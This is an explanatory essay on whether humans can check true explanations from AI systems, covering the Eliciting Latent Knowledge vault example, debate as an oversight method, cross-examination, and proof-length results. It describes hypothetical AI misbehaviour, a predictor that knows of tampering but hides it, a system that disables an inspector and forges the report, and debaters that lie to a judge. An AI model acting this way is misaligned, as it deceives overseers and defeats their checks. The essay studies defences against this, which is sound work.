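# Obfuscated and non-obfuscated knowledge: why a human may be unable to check a true explanation

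## What it means for a human to check what a machine knows

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can hold true information that no human can confirm. The explanation may be too long for anyone to read or depend on ideas that people do not have. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, sometimes call such knowledge obfuscated. Knowledge is non-obfuscated when an evaluator can establish its truth from a small part of the explanation, either alone or after hearing two AI systems argue about it. The evaluator is the person who has to decide whether a claim is right, or a limited computer program standing in for that person. Researchers define the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge using ideas from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

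### The diamond and the screen

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. It has far more sensors and moving parts than its owner could operate, so an AI system operates them. One component, the predictor, takes in the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the system carries out one whose predicted video a human would like. The owner can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are much too complicated, so the owner looks at the predicted video, sees a diamond on its pedestal, and approves.

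A robber could steal the diamond and keep the video looking right by putting a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor must have taken the screen into account. Christiano and colleagues write that the system "knows" about the theft in the sense that information about the tampering contributes to the prediction, though it doesn't appear in the output. They call such information latent knowledge. The abstract of a talk by Christiano, which Gerlach posted, describes a case without tampering, in which a video model works out the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame.

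The system could settle the matter by showing the owner a view from behind the screen, or a tear in it. More footage from the same camera would not help. But Christiano and colleagues do not think adding sensors is enough, because a system that makes sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat all of them. A person who inspects the vault is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself.

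"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor directly instead. If it answers no to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft would have happened. This works only if the answer is honest, and how to train a system to answer honestly is an open problem. An owner who cannot assume the answer is honest needs evidence, and the amount they would have to read then matters.

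### Sizes and complexity classes

Complexity theorists measure the size of a question by a number *n*, such as the number of symbols needed to write it down. An explanation has polynomial size if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It has exponential size if its length grows like 2ⁿ. For *n* = 50, an explanation of *n*³ steps has 125,000 steps, and a reader who takes one second per step would finish it in about 35 hours. An explanation of 2ⁿ steps has about 10¹⁵ steps and would take the same reader about 36 million years. Raising *n* to 51 adds about 7,700 steps to the shorter explanation and doubles the longer one.

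Theorists usually use "polynomial" to mean "small enough to handle", but this is only a rough approximation. At *n* = 50, for example, *n*¹⁰ is larger than 2ⁿ. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the version of a computation that a human can judge may have too many steps for the AI system to feasibly produce, even when the version that an AI can judge is quite short.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) connects these sizes to human oversight by modelling the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. This algorithm, which complexity theorists call a verifier, reads a statement and returns true or false. The AI system that supplies it with evidence has no computational limit. Which yes-or-no questions the pair can answer depends on the kind of help the system gives, and the standard complexity classes describe the possibilities.

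P is the class of questions that the evaluator can answer alone in polynomial time. One example is whether a driver can get from one town to another in under three hours, since a navigation program can find the fastest route quickly.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a polynomial-sized piece of evidence that lets the evaluator confirm the answer quickly. For example, finding a five-day exam timetable in which no pupil has to sit two exams at once may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished timetable against the class lists.

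coNP is the mirror image, in which every "no" has a short witness. Ask whether it is true that *no* five-day timetable works: one working timetable shows that the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the evaluator may face the job of ruling out every possible arrangement.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For example, a program can find out whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same board each time. Irving and colleagues give the examples of Go with a turn limit and of counting the prime numbers up to *n* binary digits, which requires testing 2ⁿ numbers but remembering only a running total.

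NEXP resembles NP, except that the witness and the time to check it may both be exponential in the length of the question. One example is deciding whether a given set of tile designs can cover the floor of a square room when touching edges must match and one corner tile is already in place. If the wall length, counted in tiles, is a number with fifty binary digits, the question still fits on a postcard, but the obvious witness, a complete floor plan, would show up to about 10³⁰ tiles.

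Theorists have proved that these classes nest. P lies inside both NP and coNP, because an evaluator who can answer alone can ignore any witness. NP and coNP lie inside PSPACE, because a program with little memory can try every possible witness in turn. PSPACE lies inside NEXP, because a polynomial-sized memory has at most exponentially many states, and a program that halts cannot repeat a state.

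Much less is certain about which classes differ. Mathematicians have proved that some NEXP questions, including the floor problem, lie outside NP. But nobody has proved that P differs from NP, NP from coNP, or PSPACE from NEXP. P might even equal PSPACE, in which case an evaluator could settle the board game alone. Most theorists believe that all these classes are distinct, and writers sometimes treat this as settled. Irving and colleagues, for instance, present the class of counting problems as strictly smaller than PSPACE, which is also unproved.

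Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks that a human can demonstrate, such as labelling an image, and NP to tasks that a human cannot perform but can judge by watching, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. PSPACE corresponds to debate, their own proposal, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker evaluator picks the winner.

The terms "obfuscated knowledge" and "non-obfuscated knowledge" come from a thread that Alex Ray started on a page of informal short posts on the AI Alignment Forum, while working through the vault example. Nobody in the thread defined them formally. One commenter equated non-obfuscated knowledge with NP or PSPACE, which leaves open whether the evaluator works alone or with the help of debate, and added that different small fragments of one computation could lead a human to different verdicts. The reading that includes debate is more useful,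 because a human can still check a claim if they can settle it with an opponent's help.

### Three senses of "incomprehensible"

Complexity classes measure how much there is to read, compute or remember. People who call an AI system's explanation incomprehensible often mean something else, and the word can refer to at least three different obstacles.

One reason a human may be unable to check an explanation is its length. A vault plan might have ten billion movements of doors and valves, each easy for the owner to follow, but nobody could live long enough to read them all. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, think it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has a long argument of this kind that a human could understand at each step. The complexity classes fit this case well, and showing the evaluator a well-chosen fragment has the best chance of working here.

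A short explanation can also be useless if it rests on concepts that the evaluator lacks. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the vault's camera that exploits a fact about transistors. Under conditions that look innocuous, the computer's memory becomes corrupt because of physics that no human understands. A one-page account of the attack would not help the owner. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced their work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In another exchange on the same page, the person replying to Ray said it would be hard to convey the concept of a superstring to someone in the 19th century.

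Checking an explanation that relies on a concept you lack is hard, though perhaps not impossible. A 19th-century physicist could learn the missing concept from a few years of lectures, which amount to a long explanation. Christiano and colleagues consider this remedy, with AI assistants that help people do science faster and so understand more. They worry that assistants able to teach humans everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation to train than the predictor did, and that a developer in a hurry would skip them.

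In intermediate cases, the evaluator has a concept that is wrong but still useful. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI system whose model of the world includes viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the researchers would want the system to say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has something real behind it. They do not ask the system to teach germ theory. If someone had poisoned the guests, "miasma" would be the wrong answer even though the guests looked just as ill. The researchers admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would not count a miasma case as a compelling failure of a training method.

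The remaining obstacle is that a system trained on data can become good at predicting something without any chain of inference that someone could write out, whether briefly or at length. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, and think that the second might well cost much more to train. They can imagine biology coming to consist largely of training predictive networks, with no guarantee that people would understand anything about the models except that they predict well. An evaluator can still test such a system on cases where the answer later became known, but a good record on those cases is weak grounds for trusting it in the vault, where the danger lies in cases where the owner never finds out.

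### Checking without understanding

To check a claim is to reach a justified verdict on whether it is true, while to understand it is to grasp what it means and why it holds. People often check claims without understanding them. Christiano and colleagues mention a person who writes a text and encrypts it. An equally clever observer might need exponential time to recover the text, but an observer who has the key can quickly confirm by computer what it says. The key is a witness in the sense of NP, and the observer can use it without knowing how the cipher works. Likewise, a spectator can see that the robot has landed its backflip without knowing anything about motors.

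In the vault example, by contrast, a child can understand the sentence "there is a screen in front of the camera", but nobody can confirm it from the video. People can understand the claim that the diamond is gone even if the events that led up to the theft may be beyond any human's grasp. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only claims like this one, which already mean something to the human and whose truth would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. They accept that the system may attribute to chance other important events that humans have no way even to ask about.

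They think there is a good chance that such narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that people most need answers to ordinary questions, such as whether the humans in a predicted future are really alive and healthy. If it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong, so the system does not need to be right about borderline cases. People could leave harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves.

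This argument is reasonable for the claims themselves, but it does not make the evidence for them any simpler. A claim of five plain words can rest on an exponential computation or on unfamiliar physics, and an owner who cannot check either must again trust whoever gave the answer. If the system wrongly reports that a plan would lose the diamond, the owner gives up a good plan, but if it wrongly reports that the diamond would be safe, the owner loses the diamond. The claim that the diamond is safe is therefore more dangerous to get wrong, and it is also harder to support. A single tear in the screen is enough to expose the theft, whereas a case for safety has to exclude screens, replicas, doctored cables and methods that no human has thought of. Like "no timetable works", "the diamond is safe" can be refuted by one counterexample but may have no short proof.

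## How a short debate can settle a question with a very long explanation

The owner of the vault could hire someone to look for a tear in the screen, and debate gives that job to a second AI system. Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two systems, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so Alice gains only what Bob loses. Developers would use the game to train systems. Once a system has learned to play well, it can give its opening answer without a debate.

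The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, Alice should open with the truth, because Bob would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues think only experiments can show whether the claim holds for human judges. When the judge is a computer program, they work out which questions the game can answer.

### Adding replies

We call this polynomial-time program H. With only the question *q* as input, H can answer the questions in P. If Alice may also give H a witness *x*, the class of questions is NP, and the answer is yes when some *x* makes H accept. Logicians write this as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there exists".

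Suppose the owner of the vault asks whether its doors and alarms can be set for the night so that no robbery would succeed. A list of settings is not a witness, because the owner cannot tell whether some robbery would get past them. So Alice names the settings *x*, Bob names a robbery *y* step by step, and the judge traces that one robbery against those settings. Alice can win if safe settings exist, and otherwise Bob can beat whatever she names. The answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, where ∀ means "for all". The judge still makes only one polynomial-time check, although the number of possible robberies may be exponential.

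Theorists call this class Σ₂P. It is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there exists" and "for all". NP is the first level, another reply from Alice gives the third, and a debate of *n* statements gives the *n*th. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

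Irving and colleagues match the levels above NP to training through games with more and more rounds.

### The theorem and its proof

Their theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. In optimal play, each player always makes the best available move, taking every possible reply into account.

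The proof starts from a textbook result. For any PSPACE problem there is a polynomial-time check H, and a polynomial number of moves *n*, such that the answer to *q* is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₋₁).

Irving and colleagues then let Alice choose the value after every ∃ and Bob the value after every ∀. If the whole statement is true, some value of x₀ leaves a true statement beginning "for all x₁", and Alice plays it. Whatever Bob plays next, the rest stays true, because it was true for every x₁. Alice can continue in this way until no moves remain, and H accepts. If the whole statement is false, every x₀ leaves a false statement beginning "for all x₁", so at least one x₁ makes the rest false. Bob plays that value and continues in the same way, and H rejects.

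In a small example, Alice writes a 0 or a 1, then Bob does, then Alice does again, and H accepts if the sum is even. The statement ∃a ∀b ∃c (a + b + c is even) is true because Alice can always choose her last digit to make the sum even. Without her last move, the statement becomes ∃a ∀b (a + b is even), which is false because Bob can write the digit Alice didn't, making the sum odd.

The textbook result holds because the debaters can repeatedly halve the computation they disagree about. Suppose a program uses polynomial memory, and Alice claims that it goes from state A to state B in 2⁵⁰ steps. If she is right, the program reaches some state M after 2⁴⁹ steps and gets from M to B in another 2⁴⁹. Alice names M ("there exists") and Bob picks the half that he disputes ("for all"). After 50 such rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge can check. Each state Alice names has to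 fit into a message, and it does because the program's memory is polynomial.

This works only for deterministic programs. If each step involves some noise, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable, just as each toss in a run of a thousand heads is unremarkable alone. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question. Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the process is chaotic.

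### Counting the primes below 64

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice falsely claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. In each round she divides the disputed range in two and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob picks |
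|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 2 | 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 3 | 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 4 | 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 5 | 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 50–51 |
| 6 | 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 51 |

After six rounds, Alice has committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so Alice loses. The judge has checked only six additions and tested one number, without ever seeing the column of true counts.

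Alice could have put the error elsewhere, for instance by claiming 12 primes below 32 and 7 above, but two true counts cannot add up to a false total. If her halves don't add up to her total, the judge notices at once. If they do, at least one is false, and Bob can keep challenging the false part until the dispute is about a single number. Alice's best opening is the true total, 18, because she can then give true counts at every step, and Bob ends up disputing a correct claim about a single number.

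A debate over how many primes have up to *n* binary digits takes *n* rounds, so counting the primes below 2⁵⁰ takes only 50. The best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as 2^(*n*/2), which is still exponential.

### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

Bob's choices in the prime debate could have led to any of the 64 numbers. The full explanation of why the count is 18 consists of all 64 tests, but the judge sees only one. That test is informative because Bob chose the path to it while trying to win and knowing which of Alice's counts are false. If he still ends up at a number Alice is right about, the judge can infer that she was right everywhere. A path chosen by coin tosses would be poor evidence, since in the example above only one path in 64 leads to the false claim about 51.

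The same reasoning applies to games, where a beginner can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play once, without being able to judge the moves. Irving and colleagues extend it to everyday questions. Asked where the judge should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Neither of them lists the beaches and temperatures of every destination. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. The debate stops when a player sees nothing further to say that would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure, which might have happened after any of these statements.

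Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they branch, and that a long chain of steps can be turned into a shallow tree by stating the midpoint and choosing a half. This is convincing for counts and computations, but less clear for a judgement that weighs several kinds of evidence. They suggest that one player summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but say this works perfectly only when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition.

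Halving may also help when the judge lacks the relevant concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in which Alice claims that a particular lemma is the first mistake. The dispute shrinks until Alice and Bob agree that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that she is wrong, and Alice cannot reject one of the earlier statements, because she said that this was the *first* error. The researchers expect this example to leave readers uneasy, because a sentence full of unfamiliar words may look like a valid inference and conceal a flaw. They leave open whether people can judge such sentences reliably.

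### Cross-examination

Halving requires Alice to state what happens at the midpoint. In the prime debate, this takes two small numbers. In a long computation, the midpoint is the complete state of a machine, which may be too long for the judge to read. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why ordinary debate cannot overcome this obstacle. A program with as much memory as the transcript can work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn, so a debate short enough for the judge to read can settle only questions in PSPACE.

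If Alice can describe the midpoint only loosely, she can change what she means. Suppose she claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Bob can prevent this by asking beforehand whether "between" includes 5. But when a description leaves exponentially many possible states open, he cannot ask enough questions to establish which one she means in a debate of readable length.

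Barnes and colleagues met this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water, but the water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more. The debater could defend each step by switching between these two meanings of "displacement".

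Their remedy is cross-examination. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her. Bob may later question these copies and quote their answers to the judge. The copies do not know which half of the argument he went on to challenge, and they cannot communicate with one another, so Alice cannot adapt her answers to how the debate has gone. In the iceberg case, Bob asks a copy whether "displacement" includes the air. Either answer makes one of the steps false, and he attacks that step.

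In theory this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, and the tiled floor from the previous section shows how. Alice falsely claims that the given designs can cover the floor. Bob asks one copy of Alice which tile lies at a certain position and another copy which tile lies next to it. Each copy hears about only one position, so the copies' possible answers together define a complete floor plan, though nobody writes it down. No correct plan exists, so either two neighbouring tiles clash somewhere or the tile in the corner is wrong. Bob asks about that place, and the judge looks at two tiles. If copies answer the same question differently, Bob asks several of them and quotes the contradiction. If a correct plan does exist, an honest Alice answers every question from the same plan, and Bob finds no error. Theorists can rewrite any NEXP question as a floor problem, so the method covers the whole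 class.

Barnes and colleagues report an informal impression that cross-examination also helped in their debates between people. Nobody can copy a human debater, so they devised substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the same question without having heard the rest of the debate. They had not yet tried that version when they described it.

Barnes and colleagues also worry about training. A dishonest Alice must be unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of her, while agreeing with her own other copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would gain by changing its own. If they are right, training might never settle into the optimal play that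 the theorem describes.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

A transcript of polynomial length can still be too long for a person to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow any three consecutive statements but not the whole debate. They note that the theorem still holds, because the judge can check the rules a few statements at a time and then look at the final score. However, they suspect that real people would make more mistakes this way.

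Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little a judge needs to read. Each question is *n* bits long and has a yes-or-no answer. Two debaters take turns writing bits. The judge then reads some bits of the question and the transcript, one at a time, and may use each bit to decide where to look next. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must read to always reach the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well.

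Their method applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. A polynomial-time judge is equivalent to a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which takes two input bits and produces one output bit. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate in the judge's circuit. Bob then points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if its output favours him. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. Pointing to one of *m* gates takes log₂ *m* bits, so the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits in all, or 23 bits for about a million gates. In the prime debate, Alice would have to write out a test that wrongly declares 51 prime, and Bob would point to the faulty step, so the judge would not have to do the division.

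The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) },

where DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of the problem f, and O(log n) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an extra allowance. The program may consult a polynomial-sized string of advice that depends on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The theorem needs this because the definition permits a different judge for each length of question and does not require any program to be able to find that judge. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can look at only polynomially many places in total. The debaters can drop the rounds that no judge would ever read, and a polynomial-sized table can describe everything the judge does.

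The judge cannot read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each in light of the ones before, could have looked at fewer than 2*ᵏ* different places. If the answer can depend on all *n* bits of the question, those places must include all *n*, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting the judge make random choices and err one time in three lowers this bound by at most three bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that it would be hard to prove that some problem in P needs even slightly more. A proof that a problem needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would imply that its circuits have at least 8*n* gates, and the best such bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

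Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs only about 20 queries for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That figure is log₂ of a million and leaves out the constant multiple that O(log n) allows, so it is closer to the minimum than to a guarantee. If the judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, their construction requires about 63 bits, which is still very few, and the broader conclusion stands.

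The judge reads single bits, and the method works because both debaters know the judge's circuit and can write out its operation gate by gate. No one can write out a person's judgement this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human judgements and opaque judges, such as large language models, among their open problems. The debate can still be long even though the judge reads little of it, because Alice has to write a bit for every gate. The general question is older than their paper. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) cites 1995 work by Condon and colleagues on "probabilistically checkable debate systems".

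### Optimal play and unlimited computation

All these results assume that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computation. In each round of the prime debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is false. With 64 numbers he can check them all, but with 2ⁿ numbers he may need exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the original framework also requires the honest debater to be able to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that cross-examination needs debaters with unlimited computation too, and that a judge can trust far fewer conclusions when the honest debater's computation is limited.

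The assumption also changes what it means to say that debate "reaches" PSPACE. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines a training method as reaching a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimal model gives correct answers. The human can then trust the answer provided the model is optimal, but may be unable to verify it, since a human working unaided can verify answers only to problems in NP.

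In the comments on that post, one reader argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, none can play these games optimally, so safety arguments about optimal play don't apply to the systems people actually build. Another replied that it is still worth knowing what would happen under optimal play, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it has been proven to converge given unlimited data and computation. The second reader also doubted that P describes people's abilities well, since a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP when the puzzles grow large) but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

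Irving and colleagues treat the complexity classes as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They think the analogies suggest that the judge's limits need not limit the debaters. They accept that no real system will play optimally, but they hope that debaters who come close will not try to mislead, even though they will sometimes miss an argument. They describe that hope as far from a solid argument.

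## True statements that have no short proof

Debate spares the judge from reading a long explanation. If every truth also had a short explanation, the judge could read that instead. Logicians have studied whether short explanations always exist, most closely for formal proofs, in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Some truths have no short proof, even though formal proofs are easier to check than almost any other kind of explanation.

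### Proofs of tautologies

A tautology is a statement that joins simple claims with "and", "or" and "not" and is true whichever of the claims are true. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a small example. Large tautologies can express facts that are hard to establish, such as that no five-day exam timetable works. Each simple claim then has the form "this exam is on this day", and we join the claims into a statement that the timetable breaks at least one rule. That statement is a tautology exactly when no timetable works.

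Trying every combination of truth values always proves a tautology, but *n* claims have 2ⁿ combinations. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, asked whether some other method always gives a proof of polynomial size. They define a proof system broadly, as any polynomial-time program that reads a string and outputs the tautology that the string proves. The program must output only tautologies, and every tautology must have at least one proof. The system is polynomially bounded if, for some fixed polynomial *p*, each tautology of length *n* has a proof no longer than *p*(*n*).

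They proved that NP equals coNP exactly when some proof system for tautologies is polynomially bounded. Suppose such a system exists. A short proof is then a witness that a statement is a tautology, so the question "Is this statement a tautology?" belongs to NP. A program can turn any coNP question into this form, as with the timetable, so all of coNP lies inside NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that all of NP also lies inside coNP, so the two classes are equal. Now suppose instead that NP equals coNP. The tautology question belongs to coNP, because one combination that makes the statement false is a short witness for "no". It therefore also belongs to NP, so every tautology has a short witness, and the program that checks these witnesses is a polynomially bounded proof system.

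Most theorists expect that no such system exists, and Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional one is polynomially bounded. This expectation comes partly from how hard it has been to prove that a solution is the best possible. In March 2003, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the data could add up its length. By June researchers had shown that a better route could save at most 69 units out of 855,597, but they needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, to show that no shorter route exists. There may be a short proof that nobody has found, but people have met the same difficulty in thousands of problems and know no general way around it.

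If NP equalled coNP, much of debate would also be unnecessary. When Alice named settings for the vault's doors and alarms, the judge needed Bob because Alice could not give a short proof that every robbery would fail. If the classes were equal, she could, and the judge could check her settings and proof without hearing from Bob. The same reasoning would remove any fixed number of replies, so the whole polynomial hierarchy would shrink to NP. Theorists find this hard to believe. They have proved exponential lower bounds on proof length for several restricted proof systems, but not for the ordinary systems in logic textbooks.

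Beliefs about hardness can turn out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding a combination that satisfies a list of conditions with at most three claims in each, grows exponentially with the number of claims. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that would refute the hypothesis if correct. According to the Czech report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* on Root.cz, a computer has checked a slightly weaker version of the result that would still be enough to refute it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis with others, are reviewing the work with Ryan Williams. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that their involvement does not certify the result.

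If the algorithm is right, the record of a run that finds no satisfying combination for a formula is itself a proof that none exists. For large formulas, this record is far shorter than a list of all 2ⁿ combinations, but its length still grows faster than any polynomial, so whether NP equals coNP remains open.

### A better language can shorten a proof

The length of a proof depends on the language it is written in. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which implies that if 51 pigeons sit in 50 holes, some hole contains at least two. In *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, Krajíček calls it the prime example of a tautology that is hard to prove in weaker systems.

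One such system is resolution, whose only rule is that "A or B" follows from "A or x" and "B or not x". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has exponential length. Resolution has no efficient way to count, so its proofs must come close to listing the possible arrangements.

Cook and Reckhow give a short proof in a system that also allows abbreviations. Suppose that 51 pigeons sit in 50 holes with no sharing. Remove pigeon 51 and hole 50, and if another pigeon was in hole 50, move it to the hole that pigeon 51 has left. Now 50 pigeons sit in 49 holes, still without sharing. After 49 such rounds, two pigeons sit in one hole without sharing it, which is impossible. To write a round in symbols, let *p*(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. The new arrangement is

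*q*(i, j) = *p*(i, j) or (*p*(i, 50) and *p*(51, j)).

The definition of *q* mentions *p* three times. Without abbreviations, each *q* must be written out in full, so the formulas triple in length every round. After 49 rounds, one of them would contain about 2 × 10²³ symbols. With abbreviations, a short name can stand for the new arrangement in each round, and the whole proof has polynomial size. Samuel Buss later found a polynomial-sized proof without abbreviations by showing how to count within an ordinary textbook proof system.

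Some changes of language matter less. Cook and Reckhow show that a proof in one textbook system translates into any other such system with only a polynomial change in length.

An abbreviation behaves like a new concept, so an explanation can be impractically long for an evaluator who lacks a concept and short for one who has it. In the pigeonhole proof, the evaluator can learn each new concept from a one-line definition, but human mathematics relies on thousands of concepts that take years to learn. Written proofs are short because readers already know these concepts, while formal proofs have to spell out more. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one, and its author suspects that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science.

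### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel announced a general form of this effect in 1936. Some theorems of a formal system T that can handle arithmetic have much shorter proofs in a suitably stronger system. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems of T have a proof of length n in the stronger system but only proofs longer than f(n) in T.

For example, let S be the sentence "T has no proof of S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". Suppose T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If T had such a short proof of S, T could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute S. So T has no short proof of S, and S is true. T can still prove S by checking that no string with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of S, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If we add to T the axiom that T is consistent, the argument above becomes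 a proof of S that would fill a modest number of pages when written out formally. Replacing 10¹⁰⁰ with a much larger number hardly changes this short proof.

Mathematicians have proved that some theorems of mathematics as a whole have no short proof, but the same claim about tautologies is only widely believed. The result for mathematics also follows from the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether any given statement has a proof. If a computable function of a theorem's length limited the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide this by trying every string up to the limit. Before them, Gödel had shown that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in T at all.

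S is an artificial sentence, and the theorem does not show which interesting statements also lack a short proof. When a known proof is enormous, mathematicians usually cannot tell whether the statement needs an enormous proof or whether an idea they have not yet found would give a shorter one.

### Must a person be able to read a proof?

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A list of 7,824 colours is a short proof of the first claim, and a simple program can check it in moments. To prove the second, they had to exclude 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, or about 10²³⁵⁵. Their program did this in groups and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes, which another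 program checked. A person reading twenty characters a second without stopping would need about 300,000 years to read it.

Philosophers had argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours suffice for any map. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, meaning go through it and understand it. Nobody could survey this one, so he argued that people who accepted it had to trust that the computer had worked properly, and that this belief rests on experiment. He compared the appeal to computers to an imagined case in which Martian mathematicians come to trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes a step in their proofs.

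Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs but don't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary proofs also rely on experience, since anyone who does a long calculation by hand has to trust that they made no mistake.

Teller's side is more convincing for an evaluator who wants a verdict. Whether "Simon says" deserves trust depends on what people know about Simon. If they can inspect how he works, and checkers built by other people agree with him, they have better evidence than most human referees can offer. Tymoczko's objection still holds for understanding, because a proof that nobody can survey does not teach anyone why the theorem is true.

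### A proof of 17 million lines

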